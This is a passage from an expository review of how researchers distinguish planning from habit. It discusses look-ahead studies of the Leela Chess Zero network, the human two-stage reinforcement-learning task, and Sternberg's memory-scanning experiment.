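The networks' weaker strategy could also come from either heuristics or search. A library of heuristics may lack rules for judging a position with 15 knights, but an internal search would also choose badly if the network had learned to evaluate positions only from standard chess. KataGo misjudged circular groups in a similar way, even while its search was running.

Horde is a poor test of whether the network can plan for a new goal, because nothing in the network's input states that Black has to capture every piece instead of giving checkmate. Like a planner that has no information about the closed door, the network could fail even if it searched. Chess960 changes where the pieces start but hardly changes what each move does, so it doesn't test transition revaluation.

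It is also hard to tell from these studies whether the decline is gradual. Measuring that would require a scale of unfamiliarity, and a Chess960 opening and a board with three queens are unfamiliar in different ways. The artificial boards could provide a scale because they contain from 3 to 15 knights. A steady fall in accuracy with each added knight would be graceful degradation, while a sudden fall at some number would be evidence against it. But either pattern could come from a library of rules or from an internal search with a learned evaluation, so telling these two mechanisms apart would require examining the network's activity, as researchers did with the arithmetic models.

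## Leela Chess Zero: missed checkmates and look-ahead inside the network

Researchers have examined both the mistakes and the internal activity of another chess network, used in the open-source program Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally runs Monte Carlo tree search, as KataGo does in Go, but its network still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess when it chooses each move in a single pass, without search.

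The Leela Chess Zero network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Like KataGo's network, it has a policy output and a value output. Its value output gives separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A network this strong might look ahead internally. One critic argued from its mistakes that look-ahead could explain little of its skill, but other researchers later found signs of look-ahead even in positions where the network missed a checkmate.

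### The argument from long and short mates

In 2024 a critic on the forum LessWrong tested Leela's network on composed problems, which people invent as puzzles and which often look unlike positions from real games. The critic collected 193,704 problems from a German association for chess composition, then removed those with invented rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move, which left 1,895. In 1,274 of these, White could force checkmate in fewer than ten moves.

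The network found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems, but its results did not look like those of a player who calculates. Long mates are usually harder than short ones for human players and searching programs, because there are more moves to work through, yet the network solved the long ones more often. A player who has seen a forced mate should be nearly certain of winning. The network's estimate of White's chances averaged only about 40% on the mates where it chose the right first move, however long the mate was, compared with about 30% where it chose wrongly. Even in problems it had solved, its estimate dropped to about zero when White had far fewer pieces.

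The critic concluded that the network mainly recognizes patterns. It might occasionally look ahead, but "deliberate calculation" could not account for a substantial part of its skill.

The critic partly supplied another possible explanation for the result on long mates. The composer of a short problem has few moves in which to surprise the solver, so the first move is often the surprising one, whereas in a long problem the surprise can come later. The test scored only the first move, and the first moves of the long problems may have been easier to find.

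A system that looks ahead only in short mates could therefore still do better on long ones. Suppose it guesses the first move correctly 70% of the time when that move looks natural and 20% of the time when it is surprising. If 20% of short mates and 70% of long mates start with a natural-looking move, guessing alone solves 30% of the short mates and 55% of the long ones. Now suppose the system also looks ahead and finds the answer in 30% of the short mates, independently of its guesses, but in none of the long ones. It then solves 51% of the short mates and still solves 55% of the long ones.

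Erik Jenner, who led the study the critic disputed, replied that the network probably found many of these first moves by something like luck. A move can look natural to a player who has no idea why it wins. If that happened here, the low estimates of White's chances are unsurprising and show only that these problems were too hard for the network. Jenner's study had left out every puzzle that a much weaker network could solve, so a right answer was better evidence that the network had noticed the tactic. The critic had considered such a filter but expected people to object that it selects puzzles that suit one side of the argument.

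By the end, the two held fairly similar views. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of the network's strength comes from look-ahead, and he expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

### What the network's confidence measures

The argument from confidence has a further weakness. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, compared the network's estimate for a position with its estimates for the positions one move later. If the value output has learned how well the network's own policy does, the two should roughly satisfy

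*V*(now) ≈ Σ π(*m*) · *V*(after *m*),

where π(*m*) is the probability that the policy gives to move *m*. On 8,648 puzzles in which the network chose the wrong move, its average estimate of its winning chances was 21.6%, and the weighted average one move later was 23.0%. On 23,601 puzzles that it solved, the figures were 63.0% and 70.4%.

The match is not exact, but it suggests that the estimate depends on all the moves the network might play, including the bad ones. Suppose the policy gives the winning move a probability of 45%, and the network estimates an 85% chance of winning after that move and a 3% chance after any other. The average is 0.45 × 0.85 + 0.55 × 0.03 ≈ 0.40. The network would play the winning move but still estimate its chance of winning at about 40%.

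The gap between 63.0% and 21.6% is much wider than the one the critic found, as we would expect from Jenner's reply for puzzles that are hard to guess. But it doesn't show look-ahead either, because an average over the policy's moves rises whenever the policy favours the winning move, whether through look-ahead or a learned pattern.

### Traces of a move two turns ahead

More direct evidence comes from the network's activity. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a smaller version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate on the third move, counting each player's turn as one move, by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity should contain information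 about the rook on h4 before the knight has moved.

They tested this by activation patching. For each puzzle they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's answer but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then copied the network's activity from the changed position into the original, one square in one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the move's probability.

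Patching layer 10 at the square where the third move ends, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The square of the first move and the square the researchers had changed also mattered in some layers, as expected. The largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square (from h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues set the number that controls this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect.

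The network also has heads that follow the moves of particular pieces, including 29 for rooks and 22 for knights. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from passing on information from its new square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network uses these heads to compute what the piece could do from its new square.

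A probe trained to read the square of the third move from the network's activity was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

The probe shows that the information is present, and the patching and ablation tests show that it affects the network's choice of move. Together they are good evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions. In a LessWrong post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner (2024) says the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, though he calls this anecdotal.

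Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which searching requires. Jenner strongly suspects that it sometimes does. But he points out that a network could also look ahead without searching, by examining one promising line and, if it turns out badly, falling back on a move that generally looks safe.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh move they were not very accurate, though still better than probes on a random network, so seven moves may be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

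Cruz also grouped the puzzles by which moves end on the same square, and the results differed greatly between groups. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent's reply is a capture on the square of the first move, as in the knight sacrifice on g6, and matters more if the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer seems to serve a similar function in longer lines without a checkmate. When the first three moves all end on different squares, patching any single head has little effect.

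This looks more like several specialized procedures than one general one. But the head in layer 12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, which is harder to explain if the network has learned each combination separately.

Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, where the network gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines.

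We would expect this result from a system that compares lines, but a system that doesn't could also produce it. The probabilities of all moves add up to 100%, so weakening the support for one move makes the others more likely. If the network had a separate set of learned patterns favouring each move, damaging information that one set needs would have the same effect. Cruz acknowledges not being able to tell whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

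### Right answers that the network discards

All this evidence comes from puzzles that the network solved or had two good ways to solve. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that it got wrong. They used the *logit lens*, a technique that shows what a network would output if its later layers contributed nothing. Applying it at every layer shows how the network's move preferences change from one layer to the next. The moves generally improve in later layers. In a tournament between the layers, the next-to-last layer was rated 1670 and the full network 2268.

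In many puzzles, however, an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 of them, using the difficulty filters from Jenner and colleagues and requiring that the network give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier right moves had been played. The network could therefore finish the line if someone else started it. The same thing happens in several other versions of Leela's network.

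Of the 8,648 puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the right first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. From these errors, a chess coach would probably conclude that the network plays safe out of habit and doesn't see what follows a sacrifice.

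In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force checkmate on the next turn. The network gives this move a probability of 46% at the first layer and 88% at a later one, but only 31% at the next-to-last layer and 6% at the last. It moves the queen to c8 instead. It estimates Black's winning chances at 1.4% in the puzzle position, but at 99.8% after the capture on f1.

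When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles, they found much the same signs of look-ahead. Patching at the third move's square again had an unusually large effect. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, removing the layer-12 head's connection between the third and first moves had a larger effect than removing all its other connections. In the queen sacrifice, removing that connection lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network was therefore using the third move to support the first, but not strongly enough to choose the first move.

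### Did look-ahead find the right move?

An earlier layer could also have ranked the right move first for a bad reason, so a correct answer at some layer does not by itself show that the network worked it out. In the queen sacrifice, the first layer gave most of its probability to various captures, so it probably favoured this move only because it was a capture.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this in the 3,781 forgotten puzzles where the right move was still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. They removed the connection between the third and first moves in the layer-12 head, and the corresponding connection in a layer-13 head that partly does the same job. The right move lost first place in 32.2% of the puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they instead removed the strongest other connection in each head.

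The researchers regard 32.2% as a lower bound, because information about the third move can also reach the first move's square by other routes. So look-ahead kept the right move in first place in a good share of these puzzles, but the test does not show how often it did so across all 8,648. In the other 4,867, the right move had already lost first place by the next-to-last layer.

### A preference for safe play

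To find out why the network discards right answers, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kinds of moves each layer prefers. They used scores from an older version of Stockfish for features such as the safety of the king or the threats a player faces. For each feature *c*, they calculated the average change that a layer's preferred moves would bring:

Δ*c* = Σ π(*m*) · [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(now)].

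Suppose a layer gives a probability of 60% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that reduces it by 30. The average change is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0. If a later layer shifts the probabilities to 80% and 20%, the average rises to 10. The researchers found that early and middle layers favour moves that attack the opponent's king and make threats, while later layers give more weight to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

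This is only a correlation, so the researchers also *steered* the network by changing its activity in a direction that raised or lowered the weight it gave to one of these features. The most effective change reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at the next-to-last layer. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the network then solved 519 that it had missed and missed 129 that it had solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Random changes of the same kind helped much less. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the 53 that were also in the ordinary set.

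The 71.7% is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that the network had already computed the right answers. The same steering solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles in which no layer had ever found the solution, so there was no discarded answer to recover. Steering probably also makes the network more likely to sacrifice pieces, which helps in puzzles because sacrifices there usually work.

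A less prominent result supports the researchers' explanation better. They steered the network at an early layer and recovered 240 of the forgotten puzzles in the ordinary set. The probability of the right move stayed close to its unsteered level through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement, measured in log odds, came in the final layer. The steering therefore mainly stopped the final layer from discarding the right move.

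### What training would have asked for

The network might still have been doing what it was trained to do. Its policy learned to predict how Leela's tree search would divide its visits among the possible moves, not to reproduce puzzle solutions. If the search gave more visits to quiet moves in these positions, the network should also have given those moves higher probabilities.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran that search, with its original training settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. The researchers think that the positions most likely never came up in training, and that the network carried over a preference that usually works in ordinary games. The final layer is very useful elsewhere, since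 it is rated about 600 points higher than the layer before it.

They also measured how much search Leela needs to correct the error. In one version of the program, the search used the normal policy. In the other, it used the policy read from the next-to-last layer. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which each version played the right first move:

| Search budget (positions) | Normal policy | Policy from next-to-last layer |
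|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

KataGo often kept blundering with circular groups even with far larger searches, because its network evaluated the groups wrongly until just before they were captured. Leela's network usually evaluates the position as winning once the right move is on the board, so a short search is enough to find that move.

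In many of the positions where Leela's network missed a mate in two, it had looked ahead, but a preference for safe moves outweighed the look-ahead. The errors were evidence of that preference, because the network replaced sacrifices with quiet moves far too often for this to be chance. But they could easily mislead an observer into concluding that the network hadn't looked ahead, since a mate in two involves so few moves.

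Researchers who had found the look-ahead first could have made the opposite mistake by predicting that the network would play these mates, since it represents the moves that lead to them. Sandmann and colleagues warn that identifying an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do.

### Look-ahead or multi-move patterns

The critic does not accept that this evidence shows look-ahead, and suggests in the comments on Jenner's post that the network recognizes multi-move patterns instead. It could learn that a knight move to g6 tends to be good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as that the knight sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check.

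Such a network would also need information about whether the rook can safely reach h4. Patching h4 would therefore damage its answer, and a probe might well find the rook move there. The critic argues that the tests show the network has this information but not how it got it. On this view, a network that looks ahead follows the moves and assesses the resulting position, which works even for combinations that were not in its training data, while a network that recognizes patterns must have been trained on something similar.

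Jenner sees no sharp boundary between a learned pattern and an algorithm. A network could learn the exception for one square only, for any rook check on the h-file, for all rook checkmates or for any attack that a piece can block. Each step makes the pattern more general, and the most general patterns are hard to distinguish from an algorithm. He places Leela's network somewhere in the middle, because it uses the same heads in many kinds of position. The critic replies that the parts of a pattern can be general even if the network never follows a line of moves to its result.

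The terms used here settle part of the disagreement. The experiments support look-ahead, which doesn't require comparing alternatives, but they don't show search.

One result from Sandmann and colleagues counts somewhat against an effective search inside the network. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. If the policy compared the resulting positions as accurately as the value output does, it would nearly always have preferred the right move. It may not compare them at all, or it may score positions it reaches by looking ahead less accurately than positions given as input. The evidence is not decisive, because the policy may also make the comparison and then override the result.

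The critic proposed a thought experiment to separate the explanations. A network would learn to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but one tactical pattern would appear only in the examples of moves. A network that looks ahead could follow its own moves to the end and recognize the mate, whereas one that relies on patterns would miss it. Jenner expected a network to pass this test if the missing pattern was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one. He added that the result would depend on how much computation the two outputs share. If they share most of it, the checkmate output could use what the network learned about the pattern from choosing moves, so success would not show that the network had looked ahead.

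A better test would be to train a network like Leela's on games after removing every position where a bishop can refute a sacrifice by dropping back to block a rook's checkmate. Researchers would keep other sacrifices, bishop retreats and blocked checks so that the network could learn each element separately. They would then show it pairs of positions that differ only in whether the bishop can return in time. A network that works out where the line leads should avoid the sacrifice when the bishop can block. A network that has learned only familiar combinations should play the sacrifice in both positions.

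Repeating the experiment with progressively broader gaps in the training data would also address Jenner's point that generality is a matter of degree. The researchers could first remove only blocks on the h-file, then all cases where a bishop blocks a rook's checkmate, and then all blocks by any piece. The further the network's ability extended beyond what it had seen, the less plausible it would be that the network relied on a collection of specific patterns.

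To test whether the network compares lines, researchers would need positions with a third option. Each position could contain the sacrifice that the bishop can refute, another sacrifice that wins, and a quiet move that only looks safe. When the bishop appears, a network that compares lines should switch to the other sacrifice. A network that follows a single line and falls back on general heuristics, as in Jenner's example, should choose the quiet move. Because the last layers of Leela's network favour quiet moves anyway, the researchers would also have to read its preferences at earlier layers. Otherwise they might again mistake a preference for safe play for a failure to look ahead.

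## People in the two-stage task: planners who looked like creatures of habit

Researchers would have to retrain Leela's network or alter its activity to correct what it has learned, but with people they can explain the task again. The two-stage task is a popular way to measure how much a person plans and how much they act from habit. When two researchers gave people better instructions for it, much of the apparent habit disappeared.

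### One reward, two lessons

Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the two-stage task for *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). On each trial, a participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen has its own pair of symbols, and the participant chooses one for a chance to win money. Each of these four symbols has its own probability of paying out, which drifts slowly, so the participant has to keep learning which symbol is best. The odds of reaching each screen from A or B never change.

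The task separates model-free learners, which look up stored values like the old table in the ring of rooms, from model-based learners, which plan. A model-free learner moves the stored value of each symbol it chose towards the reward that followed. A model-based learner also knows the odds that each first choice leads to each screen. Before choosing, it averages the values it expects on the two screens for each option, weighted by those odds. This is a small search, with two options and two possible outcomes for each.

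Suppose every symbol has a value of 0.5. The participant picks A, lands on the blue screen (a *rare transition*), picks a symbol there and wins. The win counts as a reward of 1, and both kinds of learner move a value halfway towards it.

The model-free learner raises A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5, so it tends to repeat A. The model-based learner raises the winning symbol on the blue screen to 0.75, while the best value on the pink screen is still 0.5. It then calculates:

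- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The model-based learner switches to B, because B is more likely to lead back to the blue screen. The model-free learner repeats A, making the characteristic mistake of crediting A with a reward that B was more likely to lead to. If the reward had come after A led to the pink screen as usual, both learners would have repeated A, so the rare transitions distinguish them.

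Researchers therefore look at how often a participant repeats the first choice. A model-free learner repeats it more after a reward, whichever screen came up. A model-based learner repeats it more after a reward that followed a common transition, but less after a reward that followed a rare one. Statisticians call this an *interaction* between reward and transition.

### How a mixed pattern became two systems

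Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each and found both patterns. The effect of reward was positive in 14 people and the interaction in ten, including seven who showed both. The researchers then fitted a model in which both kinds of learner run in parallel and share the decision:

value = *w* · (model-based value) + (1 − *w*) · (model-free value).

The median *w* was 0.39. In the example above, a learner with this weight would value A at 0.68 and B at 0.57, so it would tend to repeat A, but less strongly than a pure model-free learner.

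Brain scans seemed to support the mixture. Daw and colleagues studied activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward. They found that a combination of model-free and model-based *prediction errors*, the differences between expected and received rewards, described this activity better than model-free errors alone, which many researchers thought it reflected. The activity also looked more model-based in people whose choices looked more model-based. Daw and colleagues took these results as evidence against a separate model-free learner and for a more integrated system.

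Other researchers have often treated *w* as the balance between an automatic system and a deliberative one. But the formula gives the model-based part a correct model of the task, an assumption that Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) state explicitly in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*. If a participant plans with a different model, the formula can't represent that planning, and the resulting choices may count as habit.

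### Four rules that look like planning

Habits can also look like planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several agents on a simplified version of the task, with only one symbol on each screen and the probability of a common transition raised to 80%. One screen paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped every 50 trials.

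One of their agents, called "reward-as-cue", learned to base its first choice on the last trial alone. Its behaviour comes down to four rules:

- After a reward on the pink screen, choose A.
- After a reward on the blue screen, choose B.
- After no reward on the pink screen, choose B.
- After no reward on the blue screen, choose A.

If A leads to the blue screen and a reward, this agent switches to B, as a planner would, but without predicting where B leads. The rules work because a screen that has just given a reward is probably the better one at the moment. A researcher could still tell this agent from a planner by looking at trials before the last one, which affect a planner's choices but not this agent's.

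That check fails for another of their agents, "latent-state", which keeps a running estimate of which screen is better. If both possibilities are equally likely at first, one reward on the blue screen raises the probability that blue is better to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. The agent then follows a fixed rule and usually picks the symbol that goes with the better screen. It earned about as much as the planner, and its choices depended on earlier trials in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to their choices, but they had simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, while a human participant usually completes about 200.

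Even a basic model-free learner, which ignored the screens, showed the planner's interaction on the simplified task. When such a learner already strongly prefers the better symbol, it is likely to repeat its choice whatever happens. It is also more likely to be rewarded after a common transition, so repeated choices are correlated with rewards after common transitions. Akam and colleagues removed this false sign of planning, which was tiny on the original task, by including in the analysis whether each choice had been the better one.

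They doubt that such strategies explain most of the planning seen in people. Researchers usually explain the task to participants beforehand, and 200 trials are probably too few for them to discover the four rules. The risk of mistaking these strategies for planning is greater with animals, which train for much longer, and with people who practise so much that a distracting second task no longer disrupts their apparent planning.

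As a remedy, Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing which symbol usually leads to which screen. This is repeated transition revaluation, like shutting and reopening the door in the ring of rooms. A planner can update its odds of reaching each screen, but the four rules stop working. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports experiments with such a task.

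### Planners with a false belief

In a 2018 conference poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare investigated the opposite confusion. They simulated agents that only planned but had false beliefs about the task. One believed that a particular first symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. Another learned much more from trials with a common transition (learning rate 0.8) than from trials with a rare one (0.2). The standard analyses wrongly classified both agents as mixtures of planning and habit.

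The earlier example shows why. The table shows how much one reward changes the chosen symbol's advantage over the other, with values again starting at 0.5. The learning rate is 0.5 except in the last row.

| Agent | Reward after common transition | Reward after rare transition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Planner with a correct model | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
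| Mixture with *w* = 0.39 | +0.19 | +0.11 | +0.15 |
| Planner that thinks the other symbol is unlucky | +0.14 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Planner that learns less from rare transitions | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.06 |

Researchers interpret an average above zero as habit, and a higher number after common transitions than after rare ones as planning. By this standard, the last three agents would all count as using both, although only the mixture has a model-free part. The superstitious planner's average is −0.06 when it picks the symbol it distrusts, but it picks that symbol less often than the other, so its overall average stays above zero.

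A planner can also look habitual if it compares whole sequences of actions, such as "A, then the left symbol". Akam and colleagues mention a proposal that people plan this way. Someone who chose a sequence in advance and won with it might repeat it, including A, even if the win followed a rare transition.

### A story about a magic carpet

Feher da Silva and Hare explain in a later blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, that they had set out to study habits. Some of their participants' responses to reward fitted neither model-free nor model-based learning, and they concluded that people had misunderstood the task. They replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story, expecting it to reduce the confusion. The story removed the evidence of model-free learning, which they had not expected.

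In the magic-carpet version of the task, participants were musicians who travelled to one of two mountains and earned gold coins by playing for genies. The other version involved spaceships. Both stories explained the rare transitions that took participants to the wrong place. The probabilities were the same as in the original task.

The interaction between reward and transition was 5.9 times as large in both versions as in data that Kool and colleagues had collected with the usual kind of instructions. The 95% confidence intervals were 4.7 to 7.2 and 4.5 to 7.3. The estimates of *w* also rose:

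| Version | Participants | Lower quartile | Median *w* | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Daw and colleagues | 17 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Repeat, Kool and colleagues | 206 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Magic carpet | 21 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Spaceship | 24 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The difference is large, but the two new groups were small and the comparison groups came from earlier studies, so people were not randomly assigned to the old or new instructions. The new instructions may also make people more attentive, besides correcting a belief. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, which adapted the magic-carpet version for a clinical study, describes preparing people with a tutorial, a seven-question quiz and 25 practice trials.

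The median of 0.76 is still below 1, which could mean that participants had some remaining habit or some remaining misunderstanding, because the simulated planners with false beliefs also received weights below 1. Feher da Silva and Hare published their full argument in 2020 as *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*.

### Evidence for habit after all

Defenders of the two-system reading can point first to how people behave when the task isn't explained to them. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022) gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified version of the task without explaining it. In the first 300 trials, reward strongly affected whether people repeated a choice, and there was no clear sign of the interaction. After 900 trials, only ten of the 67 were detectably using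 a model.

The researchers also fitted three models of planners with false beliefs to these data. All three fitted worse than the standard models, including the purely model-free one. This counts against the idea that everyone who looks habitual is a confused planner, although people might hold many false beliefs other than these three. When Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues explained the task before a final session, model-based behaviour increased strongly in healthy volunteers and in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or other mood and anxiety disorders.

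People may also understand the task and still not plan. Even in the first session, the volunteers pressed the next key about 115 milliseconds faster after common transitions than after rare ones. This suggests that they had begun to expect the common screen before they used that expectation to make choices. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, participants' mouse movements similarly suggested that they often knew which screen was coming without using that knowledge in their first choice. A false model does not explain these people's choices, since they apparently had a reasonably good one.

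People may have had little reason to plan in the original task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8%. Kool and colleagues found that planning brought no benefit across a wide range of settings. They then designed a version in which planning earned more reward, and people planned more. This fits the view that the brain plans when the extra reward is worth the effort. In a later experiment, however, clearer instructions made people plan more while reducing their mental effort, which counts against that explanation, at least for the effect of instructions.

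The most direct challenge to Feher da Silva and Hare is a preregistered repeat of the magic-carpet experiment with 59 students in Madrid. The students received the same improved instructions but still looked like a mixture of planning and habit. Their average *w* was lower than in the original experiment, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.09 to 0.41. Excluding students who answered any question about the task wrongly made no meaningful difference. The interaction was weaker than in the original, but the effect of reward, the usual sign of habit, did not differ significantly between the two experiments. The students clearly planned less consistently than the original participants, but the evidence that they relied more on habit is much weaker.

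The Madrid researchers tested 59 other students with the symbols always in the same positions, which should help people form a habit of pressing a particular key. The effect of reward was larger in this group (p = 0.04 in a one-sided test), as the two-system account predicts. But the estimate of *w* hardly differed between the groups, so the two measures of habit gave conflicting results for the same students.

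The evidence from brain scans has become weaker. Researchers re-examined earlier reports of mixed prediction errors in the ventral striatum and found flaws in the analyses, which had probably produced those results. With more appropriate methods, they found no evidence of model-free prediction errors there. *Gaze data reveal distinct choice processes underlying model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* draws instead on the eye movements of 43 people. Distinct choice processes would support the two-system account, but people who plan with different ideas of the task could also move their eyes differently.

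Researchers still use the two-system reading. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether people learn to adjust the balance between the two kinds of control to suit their surroundings. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026) compared individuals on a version of the task that included a story about spaceships and aliens, 25 practice trials and an explanation of the odds. This preparation makes serious misunderstandings less likely, but a participant can know the odds and still think that one spaceship is unlucky.

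### What new instructions can test

The changed instructions are informative because they target what participants believe without changing the rewards or the odds. Jia and colleagues made their robot planners' predictions worse while keeping the search the same. Feher da Silva and Hare tried the reverse with people, improving their model of the task without changing the presumed mechanism. A purely model-free learner has no model to correct, so a better story about the transitions should hardly change its choices.

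The story could also raise *w* in a person with two systems, though, without any confused planning beforehand. Someone who finally understands the transitions may rely more on planning and less on habit. The instructions could also change the habits themselves. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* reports that people can use their knowledge of the task to revise stored values, but it found this only in participants who had received explicit instructions. These participants might choose by looking up a value and still appear to plan, like the Dyna agent that replayed its steps in the ring.

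Feher da Silva and Hare therefore examined the remaining effect of reward more closely. In the spaceship version, the first screen could show different pictures with the same meaning. If a reward strengthened a habit tied to one picture, it should have had less effect when the next trial showed another. The effect was similar across pictures, which they take as evidence that participants had a mistaken model of the task. But as Akam and colleagues point out, a participant need not divide the task into the same states as the experimenter. A model-free learner that stored values for the meanings of the pictures would also transfer what it had learned from one picture to another.

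A particular false belief leads to a more specific prediction. In the example above, a planner who distrusts A should respond to an average reward by choosing B more often, whether it has just picked A or B. A simple model-free learner should instead become more likely to repeat whichever symbol was rewarded. Researchers could ask participants before the task whether either symbol seems unlucky, analyse their choices of the two symbols separately, and then correct the belief in a randomly chosen half. If the difference between the symbols disappeared only in the corrected half, that difference would be much harder to attribute to habit.

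## Memory-scanning times and the limits of latency

Response times are another source of evidence, and researchers can record them without changing what a subject believes or looking inside a network. In the ring of rooms, the planner took longer when it had more rooms to check, while the table answered every question equally fast. Psychologists have timed mental steps since the nineteenth century. The best-known experiment of this kind gave a very regular result, and psychologists have argued about what it shows ever since.

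### A probe and a short list

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) showed eight students a random series of one to six digits, each for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second pause and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been in the series and another if it had not. The students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so Sternberg could learn little from their mistakes and studied their response times instead.

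The average time rose with the number of digits *s* in almost a perfect straight line:

response time ≈ 397 + 38*s* milliseconds.

The line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. Sternberg interpreted the 397 milliseconds as the time for everything that did not depend on the list, such as seeing the digit and moving the hand, and the 38 milliseconds as the time to compare the test digit with one digit in memory. If the mind makes the comparisons one after another, which is called *serial* processing, each extra digit adds the same delay. In *parallel* processing, several comparisons run at once.

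Sternberg got a second clue from the "yes" and "no" answers. To answer "no" correctly, a person has to compare the test digit with the whole list. To answer "yes", the person could stop at the match, after an average of (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons for a list of *s* digits, or 3.5 for six digits. If people do stop there, the line for "yes" should rise half as steeply as the line for "no".

In Sternberg's first experiment, the slopes for "yes" and "no" answers differed by 9.6 milliseconds per digit, mainly because "yes" answers were unusually fast for lists of one digit. For lists of two to six digits, the difference was only 3.1 milliseconds, which could be due to chance. In a second experiment, six students used the same list for many trials in a row. The overall slope was 38.3 milliseconds per digit, and the slopes for "yes" and "no" differed by only 1.6. Sternberg concluded that people scan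 the whole list even after finding a match, which could save time if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the scan.

In Sternberg's scan, the student compares a test digit with stored digits. This is not search in the sense that matters for planning, because the student does not predict or score the outcomes of different actions. Even if Sternberg was right about the scan, the rising times came from a system that consulted a stored list.

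### How a parallel process can produce the same line

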